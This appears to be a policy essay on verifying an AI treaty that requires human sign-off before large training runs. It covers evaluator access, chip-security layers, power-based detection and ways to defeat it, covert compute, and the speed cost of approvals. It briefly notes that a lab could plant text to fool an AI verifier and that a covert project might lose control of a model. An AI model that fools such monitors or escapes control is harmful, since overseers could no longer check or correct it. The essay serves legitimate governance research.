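Anthropic has since begun to give METR the staff-like access it promised, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic has given up its veto over what they publish and can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

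OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo is sending six people for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A similar term in a treaty would defeat the purpose of the reviewer's interview.

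Six inspectors could spend a lot of time on each approval if they had no other work. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Six inspectors working 45 weeks a year would have 270 person-weeks, or nearly 39 for each of seven approvals, which is more than METR spent on its whole assessment. In practice, the team could check the approvals in a fraction of its time and spend the rest looking for work that nobody submitted.

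Critics worry more about whether the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close socially to AI company staff, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard. The standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from softening a finding in the hope of being invited back.

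These objections seem right about voluntary arrangements, and a treaty could meet most of them. If inspectors had a legal right of entry and an international body paid them, the laboratory could not punish a harsh report by ending their access. The body could also require that inspectors not work for any inspected laboratory for some years before or after their service. The social ties would be harder to remove, because few people understand frontier training runs and most of those who do have worked together. Pairing inspectors from rival countries would help more than requiring further disclosure.

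### Secrecy, espionage and surveillance

Laboratories have good reason to fear spying, and pairing inspectors from rival countries increases the risk. Some algorithmic secrets are small enough for an inspector to memorize. Anthropic told METR, an American evaluator, that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, even though no foreign government was involved. It would be very unlikely to show that information to a Chinese official, and a Chinese laboratory would be just as wary of an American one.

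Checking a human checkpoint rule should reveal less confidential information than checking a ban on research, since much of the work is comparing records. An inspector can match fingerprints and start times without learning how a method works, and AI-assisted review could report only whether a job matched its approval. Scher and Thiergart also describe trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and don't give either side the other's sensitive data. They discuss these mainly for testing models, but an inspector's program could also use them to check training code and report the result. They doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state.

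Where the technology is not ready, Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors more physical access instead. That makes early agreements possible, but inspectors would see more of what laboratories want to hide. This exposure seems tolerable for a handful of large decisions a year. Inspectors could read each file in a guarded room on the laboratory's own machines, without phones, and take away only their finding.

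Comparison can't settle whether the file was complete or whether the reviewer knew the subject. Someone from outside who understands the method has to judge that. The two sides could give this task to experts from a third country, while the rival's inspectors check the dates, signatures and matches. This arrangement would still require some trust, and a suspicious government might refuse it.

The checks would also burden staff. Scher lists both monitoring software on work devices and secure offices where personal devices are forbidden, and warns that badly designed mechanisms could serve political repression or suppress legitimate research. A government that already spies on its scientists could use the checks to justify more surveillance.

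Most of this surveillance looks unnecessary for a declared laboratory under a human checkpoint rule. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Claude writes nine-tenths of Anthropic's code, so the agents' logs already hold most of what inspectors could learn by watching engineers type. Inspectors would use signed files and interviews to check the decisions that people still make. These sources could miss forbidden research that an employee does at home on a private computer, but so would monitoring software on the office laptop.

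## What AI chips and data centres can reveal

Chip-hours are a good check on a laboratory's log because chips are easier to track than the other inputs to AI research. Someone can carry code and model weights out of the building on a disk, and electricity has so many other uses that a power bill is weak evidence of AI research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore proposes checking AI development by accounting for what the chips did.

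The chips are expensive and come from few factories. IFP says some complete racks cost over $3 million. It estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. It also cites a projection that a single training run could draw 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1 gigawatt.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres, because a developer can spread one run over many smaller sites. Inspectors can count chips in person or direct a video tour remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a newer method, which times a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. The chip identifies itself with a secret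 key, but anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to answer in its place.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues limit their framework to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors have to establish four things:

- The laboratory did the computation it declared.
- That computation followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
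- The state has no large undeclared clusters of chips.

A cheater needs to defeat only the weakest of the four checks. The framework has six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could establish all four if it worked fully.

The first layer relies on security features inside the chips. One of these, secure boot, allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which can then keep a signed record of the code, data and model it runs. No other layer gives such a detailed view. But it depends on the strong assumption that a state cannot tamper with chips in its own buildings. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

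Network taps, the second layer, copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should produce. A tap can expose a false record from a compromised chip, but only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. The strongest version also requires new hardware, because manufacturers often build the fastest links into the same package as the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) avoids this problem by monitoring only the data centre's connection to the outside world. A device fingerprints and timestamps all traffic crossing that connection, and the operator must later show that the declared work accounts for it. Catching computation whose results stay inside the data centre would presumably require another layer.

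The third layer combines physical sensors with repeat calculations. The sensors record power, heat or electromagnetic emissions, and inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computation the chips did. Trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work, and inspectors look for activity that the declarations don't explain. The sensors work even when a chip's records are false and its traffic is encrypted. But they are imprecise, so a small hidden job can fall within the margin of error. Narrowing that margin might require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

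The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes work only if somebody who knows about a violation reports it, so they fail if the group is small and loyal. Interviews rely on the difficulty of keeping a lie consistent across a group, and they fail against a few well-rehearsed people. National intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept messages without the other state's cooperation, but third countries would find their evidence hard to check. These layers also protect the technical ones, because a state that wanted to alter its chips or meters would need engineers, any of whom might talk.

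Automation makes whistleblowing and interviews less effective, because fewer people need to know what a laboratory is doing. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. A laboratory that hands most of its research to AI agents could involve far fewer people. Human checkpoints would partly offset this, since they would require several people to know about every large run.

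If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5^3). But a state that controls the building could attack taps and meters together, so the true figure would probably be lower.

### How close the technology is

Baker and colleagues think that the layers based on people could start with little preparation, while the others will probably remain evadable until research makes substantial progress. They give no dates. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort.

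In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of add-on in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. This was a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought most other mechanisms needed years of research. In August 2026, IFP reported that most of the promising technologies still had no working prototype. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world were working on them.

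Researchers have made more progress with simple sensors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers using power, network and chip data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The operators were cooperative, though, and power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing.

In other tests, operators tried to hide the training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, summarises two such studies from earlier in 2026. Their classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate on undisguised work. When operators used a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on to a model, detection fell as low as 48% in one study and 43% in the other. A second test in the first study, which looked for each update to the model, raised detection back to at least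 98%.

In November, Kimpson tested a detector that learned what the declared work looks like and flagged everything else, rather than learning what training looks like. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, served a small model or trained one. Attempts to disguise training included alternating it with inference and running both at the same time. In continuous monitoring, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

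On 100,000 chips, each with its own meter, that rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and still catch a large run, which would set off thousands of meters together, but they would miss small jobs. The rate is also uncertain because the chip was serving a model for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson's operator did not adapt to the detector, whereas a state would.

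The greater danger is that a cheat corrupts the recordings the detector learns from. Adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold left the detector unable to detect the best-disguised training, without causing any extra false alarms. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and then test the detector with disguised training of their own.

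### How much work a power meter can miss

Kimpson's detector looks at the pattern of the current to tell what kind of work is running. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much work the total energy could conceal. The answer depends on how much energy an operation takes, which the operator can change by choosing different number formats or data. The energy limit is

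hidden operations ≤ [(*e*_max − *e*_min) × *D* + *S*] / *e*_hidden

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, and *e*_max and *e*_min are the most and least energy that each could take. *S* is the uncertainty in the energy the machine uses when it isn't computing, and *e*_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. On an Nvidia A100 chip, a declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a hidden one as little as 0.51. An operator who does the declared work with as little energy as possible therefore frees enough for about two hidden operations per declared one, before counting *S*.

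The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time. In the worst case, declared work takes 42% of the period, and hidden work fills the other 58% at double speed in a simpler number format. The hidden work then equals 1.16 times (0.58 × 2) what the chip could do in the whole period in its declared format. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but a schedule that the researchers constructed still hid 0.41 times that full-period amount. Power readings alone are therefore a weak check on how much computation a chip does.

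Inspectors can detect hidden computation much better with extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under known chip settings. With the tightest restrictions, the maximum share of computing capacity that an operator could hide falls to 0.059. If that figure also held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide the equivalent of 5,900 chips. That is enough to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about two days, but reaching 10^26 would take more than six months. Power accounting is therefore better suited to verifying a human checkpoint on the very largest runs than to verifying a low ceiling.

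### Which terms of an agreement chips can show

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a threshold can count total operations or operations per second, and that the agreement must name the types of chip it covers. A human checkpoint on training runs needs to count total operations, because a developer could stay under a limit on operations per second by doing the same run more slowly on fewer chips. Operations per second are more useful for deciding which sites need monitoring.

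| Term of the agreement | What chips and data centres could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Number of chips, hours and power, with samples re-run | How capable the model will be |
| Start of a run | A jump in power and a change in its pattern | Whether the code is the approved code, until someone compares them |
| Interval between runs | Time between the end of one run and the start of the next | Whether one long "run" produced several models |
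| Training or inference | Power patterns and traffic between chips | Disguised or mixed work |
| Which model does the research | Signed records of the weights in use | The purpose of each task |
| Share of compute spent on research | Total computing time | Which part was research |
| Quality of the human review | Nothing | Whether the reviewer understood the request |

The first three rows are the most promising. Reinforcement learning blurs the split between training and inference, because the model produces many answers and learns from the graded results. The same chips may alternate between the two. Baker and colleagues treat this kind of classification only as a supplement, since it is too coarse to show whether a particular piece of training was allowed.

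### Signing for a training run

Hardware could, however, link a run to a person's decision. Designated reviewers would each hold a private cryptographic key, which produces signatures that others can check but not forge. Baker and colleagues describe most of the parts, including chips that slow down unless they keep receiving a signed licence. For a human checkpoint, the steps could be as follows:

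1. The laboratory computes a fingerprint of the code, settings and data for the run.
2. Each reviewer signs that fingerprint with their own key.
3. The chips, or secure devices attached to them, check the signatures and the files before starting.
4. The licence covers a fixed amount of compute, after which the reviewers must sign again.

This would have prevented both problems in the imaginary inspection. The chips would have rejected the unapproved dataset, and the failed run could not have restarted before the reviewer signed.

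A single chip cannot easily detect whether it is part of a large run. Scher and Thiergart discuss a limit on data links that could solve this. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast connections within the group but only slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. If fast links between groups opened only with the reviewers' signatures, large runs would need approval and ordinary inference would not. Experiments that fit within one group would escape this control.

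States would also have to decide who holds the keys. If a rival held one of the required keys, it could stop a laboratory's work by refusing to sign. Baker and colleagues suggest instead that only a few known chips, belonging to the operator, could issue licences. The rival would monitor all communication with those chips, so it would see each licence but could not block it. The operator would keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case of sabotage. States that want only proof of approval would probably find this easier to accept than a foreign veto.

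A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved a particular set of files before the run, but not that this person read or understood them. A busy reviewer could lend the key to an assistant or let an AI agent use it. A device that required the reviewer's own fingerprint would make sharing the key harder, but the reviewer could still approve the files without thinking. Inspectors would still have to question reviewers and examine their files. The keys would also be only as reliable as the chips that check them, so the weaknesses of the first layer would apply here too.

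### Why AI research looks like ordinary inference

A rule on who or what may do AI research is much harder to check from outside than a rule on training runs. A programmer at a bank might ask a model to repair a program that loads data, and an AI agent at a laboratory might ask another copy of the model for the same repair as part of building the model's successor. The chips turn text into code in both cases, so patterns in power use and network traffic would show little or no difference.

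Inspectors could instead examine the content of inference. Scher considers running classifiers over all of it, including users' prompts, the models' answers and the models' use of other software. This would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster, since inference needs relatively few chips and a laboratory could move the forbidden inference elsewhere. It would also expose users' medical questions, companies' unpublished code and the laboratory's best ideas. Even an accurate classifier would need a rule for customers who do their own AI research, and a laboratory could pose as such a customer through a front company.

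IFP suggests that a trusted AI system could do the reading, report only whether a breach had occurred, and then have its memory wiped. This would reduce the exposure, but the laboratory could plant text to fool the system. IFP expects a "constant cat-and-mouse game" and would combine several methods.

A less intrusive option is to measure how much inference the laboratory's own staff and agents use, without reading its content. Inspectors would check that customer accounts belonged to real customers and count all other use as internal. The total would include a lot of non-research work, such as accounting or customer support, but a cap on internal use could allow for that. This method would work better for verifying a limit on research compute than for verifying a rule that particular projects need approval.

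States that trusted none of these methods would have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes letting inspectors see all work on the chips or, as a last resort, switching the chips off while a rival's inspectors watch. Switching them off would be easy to verify, but it would end the economic benefits of inference and stop the work that human checkpoints are meant to allow.

### A proposed verification consortium

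IFP wants an AI Verification Consortium to turn these ideas into equipment that governments could use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, would lead it jointly with industry, and philanthropists would help to pay. The consortium would decide what to verify and by when, fund technical teams, run competitions and advise diplomats. It would also give researchers access to hardware they could test, tamper with and break, and coordinate building a complete verifiable data centre.

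The proposal has no overall budget. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars and hopes that companies will supply hardware. IFP also requests $84 million a year in the same plan, but that is for CAISI as a whole.

The most useful part may be IFP's "adversarial grand challenge", in which teams would each receive a small cluster, sign mock agreements and try to enforce them on one another. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. One of the mock agreements could require two human signatures before any run above a certain size. This would test the adaptive cheating missing from Kimpson's experiment, though IFP admits that no competition could match a determined state's efforts.

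IFP acknowledges that American leadership could make foreign governments trust the technology less, but considers speed more important than international support at this stage. That is reasonable for early prototypes but riskier for equipment China would have to install in its own data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that all parties examine and perhaps develop together. If Chinese engineers joined only after the design was finished, they might have to repeat much of the security testing before their government would accept it.

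## Secret projects and how fast they could catch up

The hardest case for a human checkpoint rule is a state that obeys it only where inspectors can look. Its declared laboratories submit their requests, wait for signatures and pass every inspection, while AI agents on undeclared chips do similar research without waiting for anyone. The covert project never has to fall behind the declared laboratories, because someone can carry their approved models and code to the hidden site on a disk.

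How dangerous a secret project is depends on how much research a state can do with the chips it can hide and how long the project can run before someone finds it.

### What eight chips can discover

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to add up the compute used in the experiments and note how much hardware the researchers had. About half of the improvements would have been possible on eight H100 chips. About half would also have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP. The experiments behind the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight older chips.

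The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so a laboratory with eight would not have to hide them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

But all 18 improvements that took less than 10^21 FLOP date from 2023 or earlier. Of the eight from 2024, seven took at least 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If 16 H100s do 10^22 FLOP in a week, eight H100s would need nearly six months to repeat the experiments behind a typical 2024 improvement. Barnett found that the compute behind each improvement had grown about 2.5 times a year, excluding improvements that needed almost none. If the trends continue to 2028, the median improvement will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Some of this growth may have occurred only because researchers had more chips to use.

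The estimates could be too low or too high. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the research took more compute than they show. But researchers who were short of chips would stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett also left out improvements made after pretraining and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish.

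### Proving an idea at scale

Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Scher also cites a study which found that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the size of the training run. Barnett mostly counted the first experiments, not the later tests at scale. A covert project with eight chips could therefore build up a long list of promising ideas without knowing which ones work in a large model.

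A secret project could try out its new methods in a declared laboratory. That would reveal the secret research under a ban like the draft treaty's, which allows only listed methods. A human checkpoint rule allows new methods, so reviewers would have to ask for the experiments that led to a method and look for them in the laboratory's chip records. A laboratory that already knew the answer could repeat the successful experiments for show, without spending resources on the failures.

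The state could also hide a larger cluster. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a version of Llama 3.1 that took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is right, 1,000 hidden chips of the same kind could repeat that training run in about four months.

### When a project no longer needs rare experts

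Until recently, a covert project would also have needed people who could do frontier research. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them worldwide, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. Agencies can notice when well-known researchers stop publishing or change jobs without explanation, and can try to recruit some of them.

Automation weakens this check. Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a covert project will need only compute. Copies of a model would do the work, and they don't travel, resign or talk to their families. The problem is worse under a human checkpoint rule than under a ban, because the declared laboratories go on producing better AI researchers for the covert project to copy.

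With this change, the project needs chips for its agents as well as its experiments, which leaves one new trace. Someone also has to copy each new model out of the declared laboratory. Inspectors could require a record of every copy of the weights, so a cheater would have to involve somebody with access to that record.

### A simple catch-up model

Suppose the states that keep the rule are *L* months ahead of the covert project, and the project moves *r* times as fast as they do. It gains *r* − 1 months on them every month, so it draws level after

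*L* / (*r* − 1) months

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so *L* = 6 is a reasonable starting point for a Chinese covert project. The table gives the number of months the project would need to catch up.

| Lead of the states that comply | *r* = 1.1 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 | 12 | 6 |
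| 3 months | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 month | 10 | 2 | 1 |

If *r* is 1 or less, the project never catches up. An American covert project could start from the leading model, so it would have no gap to close. At *r* = 1.5, it would gain six months on everyone else in its first year.

Skipping the approvals raises *r*, but scarce compute lowers it. A rough way to combine the two is

*r* = *s* × *c*^*b*

Here *s* is how many times faster research goes without approvals on the same chips, *c* is the project's compute as a fraction of its rival's, and *b* measures how strongly the pace of research depends on compute. Suppose *s* is 2 and the project has 1% of its rival's compute. If *b* is 0.1, *r* is about 1.26 and the project catches up in 23 months. If *b* is 0.3, *r* is about 0.5 and the project falls further behind. The project matches its rival's pace when *b* is about 0.15, a value that implies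 a laboratory would slow down by 29% if it lost nine-tenths of its chips.

Nobody has a good estimate of *b*. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure a related quantity, how easily research labour can replace compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a covert project could make up for missing chips with more or better AI researchers. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The data were limited, and the answer depends almost entirely on which model is right.

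The formula also supports a light rule. If approvals slow honest laboratories by only a tenth, *s* is about 1.1, and a secret project with 1% of the compute falls behind even when *b* is only 0.1.

Theft shortens the lead, *L*. If the project steals its rival's newest model, the lead might fall from six months to one, and at *r* = 1.1 the time to catch up falls from 60 months to ten. A thief who can steal every new model will stay close behind even with an *r* below 1. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded in 2025 that spies could steal models from the best AI data centres then in use. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the security needed to keep out the most capable state spies, whose organisations can have more than 1,000 staff. Better security may give the states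 that comply more time than better inspections would.

The model's main simplification is treating *r* as constant. If each new AI model speeds up the research that produces the next, *r* rises as the project goes on. A project whose *r* began at 1.1 and rose by 0.05 every month would close a six-month gap in under 14 months instead of 60. The declared laboratories' research would accelerate too, but approvals would take up a growing share of their time as the rest of their work got faster.

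### How many chips a state could hide

China could plausibly hide a large stock of chips because it already has many smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. American inspectors could not find these chips from ordinary sales records. If China declared nine-tenths of the median figure and hid the rest, it would have 66,000 H100-equivalents for a covert project, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two and a half weeks.

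Hiding 66,000 chips in one place would be difficult but perhaps possible. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can spot most facilities with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. These judgements assume no attempt to hide the site. With active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

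The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a plan that recommends, but does not predict, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a contributor, reports the plan's estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare.

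Those estimates come from a plan in which the two countries also control the supply of new chips. This matters because a fixed hidden stock soon shrinks relative to declared compute. If declared compute kept growing 3.3 times a year, a hidden 1.5% share would fall to about 0.14% in two years. A treaty that required signatures but did not control chip sales would let the covert project grow as well.

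Electricity use is another way to look for hidden chips, including those spread over many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use power so steadily. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. BC Hydro, a power company in British Columbia, looked for cannabis growers who were stealing power by comparing the electricity entering its local lines with what customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts at the peak. The company cut the theft by more than 80%.

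A more careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a business that already uses at least five times as much power as they do. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 suitable sites. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would take about 130 groups of 16 chips, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year. But many of Barnett's improvements needed only a single group of 16 chips, and a 95% chance of finding one group would take nearly 112,000 inspections a year.

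Parshall chose a limit of two years because, under a treaty that slowed progress sharply, a longer run would be obsolete before it finished. At today's pace, the limit is about four and a half months. Human checkpoints would let progress continue, so the limit would fall between the two. A shorter limit forces a cheater to use more chips at once but gives inspectors less time, and the number of inspections needed each year stays about the same.

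This method relies on trustworthy data from the power company, so it is better suited to catching a private company than a government. A state could falsify the readings or generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and note that some naval reactors already produce electricity on that scale.

Finding hidden chips is useful only if hiding them breaches the agreement. A rule that only requires human checkpoints would forbid unapproved work but not secret hardware, so the owner of a hidden cluster could claim it was used for weather forecasting. The agreement would also need to require states to declare every cluster above a certain size. Inspectors could then establish a breach without proving what the chips had been used for.

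### Finding a project that nobody has declared

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. The model is a programme at the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in a secret state project, money may matter less than safety, so Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

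*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Splitting a secret project across many small sites makes it harder to see from above than one big site, but more people could find out about it. A project with 130 sites needs 130 willing hosts, and Parshall expects each group of 16 chips to need about one visit a year from a technician. Electricians and internet providers might also notice. A state can order its employees to keep quiet, but it has less control over what they tell a foreign embassy.

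Intelligence agencies can investigate organisations and people they already suspect, for example by following payments for chips or staff. To find unknown projects, they would first have to work out who might be running one. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own satellites and similar means to check compliance, and prohibited the other from interfering. An AI treaty could copy that clause.

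Public records also help. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a tiny fraction of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in, but more than enough for an eight-chip laboratory.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and the officials most likely to know of a secret project. Scher includes lie detector tests but would treat a failed test only as a reason to look further. Scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. Sting operations could offer people chips or a job on a fictitious secret project to see who accepts. National leaders could order their staff to report any secret project, even one that a superior had approved. In 1973 the CIA's director gave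 a comparable order about activities outside the agency's charter.

These methods mostly produce suspicion, and someone has to enter the building to get proof. Scher proposes international search warrants, which might need approval from a judge appointed with the host country's consent. Research tends to leave notes, code and records of experiments, so a search could show what a site was for even if its chips were idle. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by allowing short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, which the state has no right to refuse.

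No state has ever used that right, so the precedent is untested. Speed would also matter more for AI than for chemical weapons. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, which a few people could load into a van before the inspectors arrived. A site with 10,000 chips would take longer to clear, and even a small site would probably still have unusual wiring and cooling after the chips were gone.

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective methods against covert projects. Both are available now, and Scher and Thiergart think states could use spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews within a year.

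### Whether detection would come in time

Anthropic argues that AI is much harder to police than earlier weapons because training runs use general-purpose inputs and are far easier to conceal than missile silos. It also sees an enormous incentive to cheat secretly, since whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. Anthropic treats verifiability as a higher standard than detectability, and thinks even detectability is much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies. It cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build.

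The comparison with silos is fair for a single run, which may be over in weeks, while a silo stays in place for years. It is less convincing for a whole covert project. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, points out that data centres and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure. To overtake its rivals, a project also has to keep its chips running and its people silent month after month. Other states don't have to catch the first unapproved experiment, as long as they catch the project before it wins, while they can still respond.

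The catch-up model shows how much time they might have. Suppose that all the methods together have a 5% chance of exposing the project in any month. The chance of exposing it within *t* months is

1 − 0.95^*t*

If inspectors have a 5% chance each month of detecting a secret project, they have about a 95% chance of detecting one that needs 60 months to catch up before it does so. If the project needs only 12 months, the chance is 46%. If other states need four of those 12 months to respond, inspectors must detect the project in the first eight, and the chance falls to 34%. The 5% is only an illustration, and the formula somewhat overstates the chance of detection, because a project that has gone undetected for a year is probably better hidden than most.

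The reply to Anthropic therefore holds against a slow project with few chips and no stolen models. It fails if the cheat has stolen the newest weights, or if automated research speeds up so much that *r* keeps climbing. A covert project whose agents work without human approval could also lose control of a model before it caught up.

The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification, according to the article in War on the Rocks. States could similarly require approval only for training runs too large to hide, and accept that experiments on a few chips will go unseen. The nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades, and a covert AI project would likewise keep whatever it learned from its small experiments. But it would still have to prove its ideas at scale, on chips that are much harder to hide.

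## What checkpoints would cost in speed and competitiveness

Waiting for approvals would slow the laboratories that obey a human checkpoint rule. Every month they lost would help a covert project or a rival outside the agreement overtake them. The slowdown would depend on how long reviews take compared with the work between them, which AI is shortening.

### A fixed wait in a faster process

Take a developer that needs *M* weeks of work to produce each generation of its model. If human checkpoints stop that work for a further *W* weeks, a generation takes *M* + *W* weeks, and the developer loses this share of its pace:

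1 − *M*/(*M* + *W*) = *W*/(*M* + *W*)

The table applies the formula to a two-week wait and adds the longest wait that would keep the loss to a tenth.

| Weeks of work per generation | Pace lost to a two-week wait | Wait that costs a tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11% | 12 days |
| 8 | 20% | 6 days |
| 4 | 33% | 3 days |
| 2 | 50% | A day and a half |

As automation speeds up research, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the time needed for each generation, even if reviews take no longer than before. But a laboratory that needs only two weeks per generation is also the one that most needs oversight. Even with a two-week wait for each approval, it would produce 13 generations a year, compared with about three for a laboratory that took 16 weeks per generation and had no checkpoints.

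The formula assumes that everything stops during a review, but in the imaginary case of models A and B, A kept experimenting while the reviewers considered its new scoring method. If other useful work continues at half the normal rate, a two-week wait counts as one week, which slows the pace by 6% at 16 weeks per generation and by 33% at two weeks per generation. Gould and Bostock's estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only 126 days also suggests a smaller slowdown than the formula gives.

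Managers already take time to decide whether to start a large run, so *W* should include only the extra days that checkpoints add. Some of those days may be avoidable. A request that needs three days of reading takes two weeks if it also waits 11 days in a queue, so hiring more reviewers is probably the cheapest way to shorten the wait.

### The part that stays at human speed

Amdahl's law limits how far *M* can fall. Suppose a generation took 40 weeks before automation, and people must still do a tenth of the work, or four weeks, at their own speed. AI does the other 36 weeks of work *s* times faster.

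| AI's speed on its share (*s*) | Weeks per generation | With a two-week approval | Pace lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 13 | 15 | 13% |
| 12 times | 7 | 9 | 22% |
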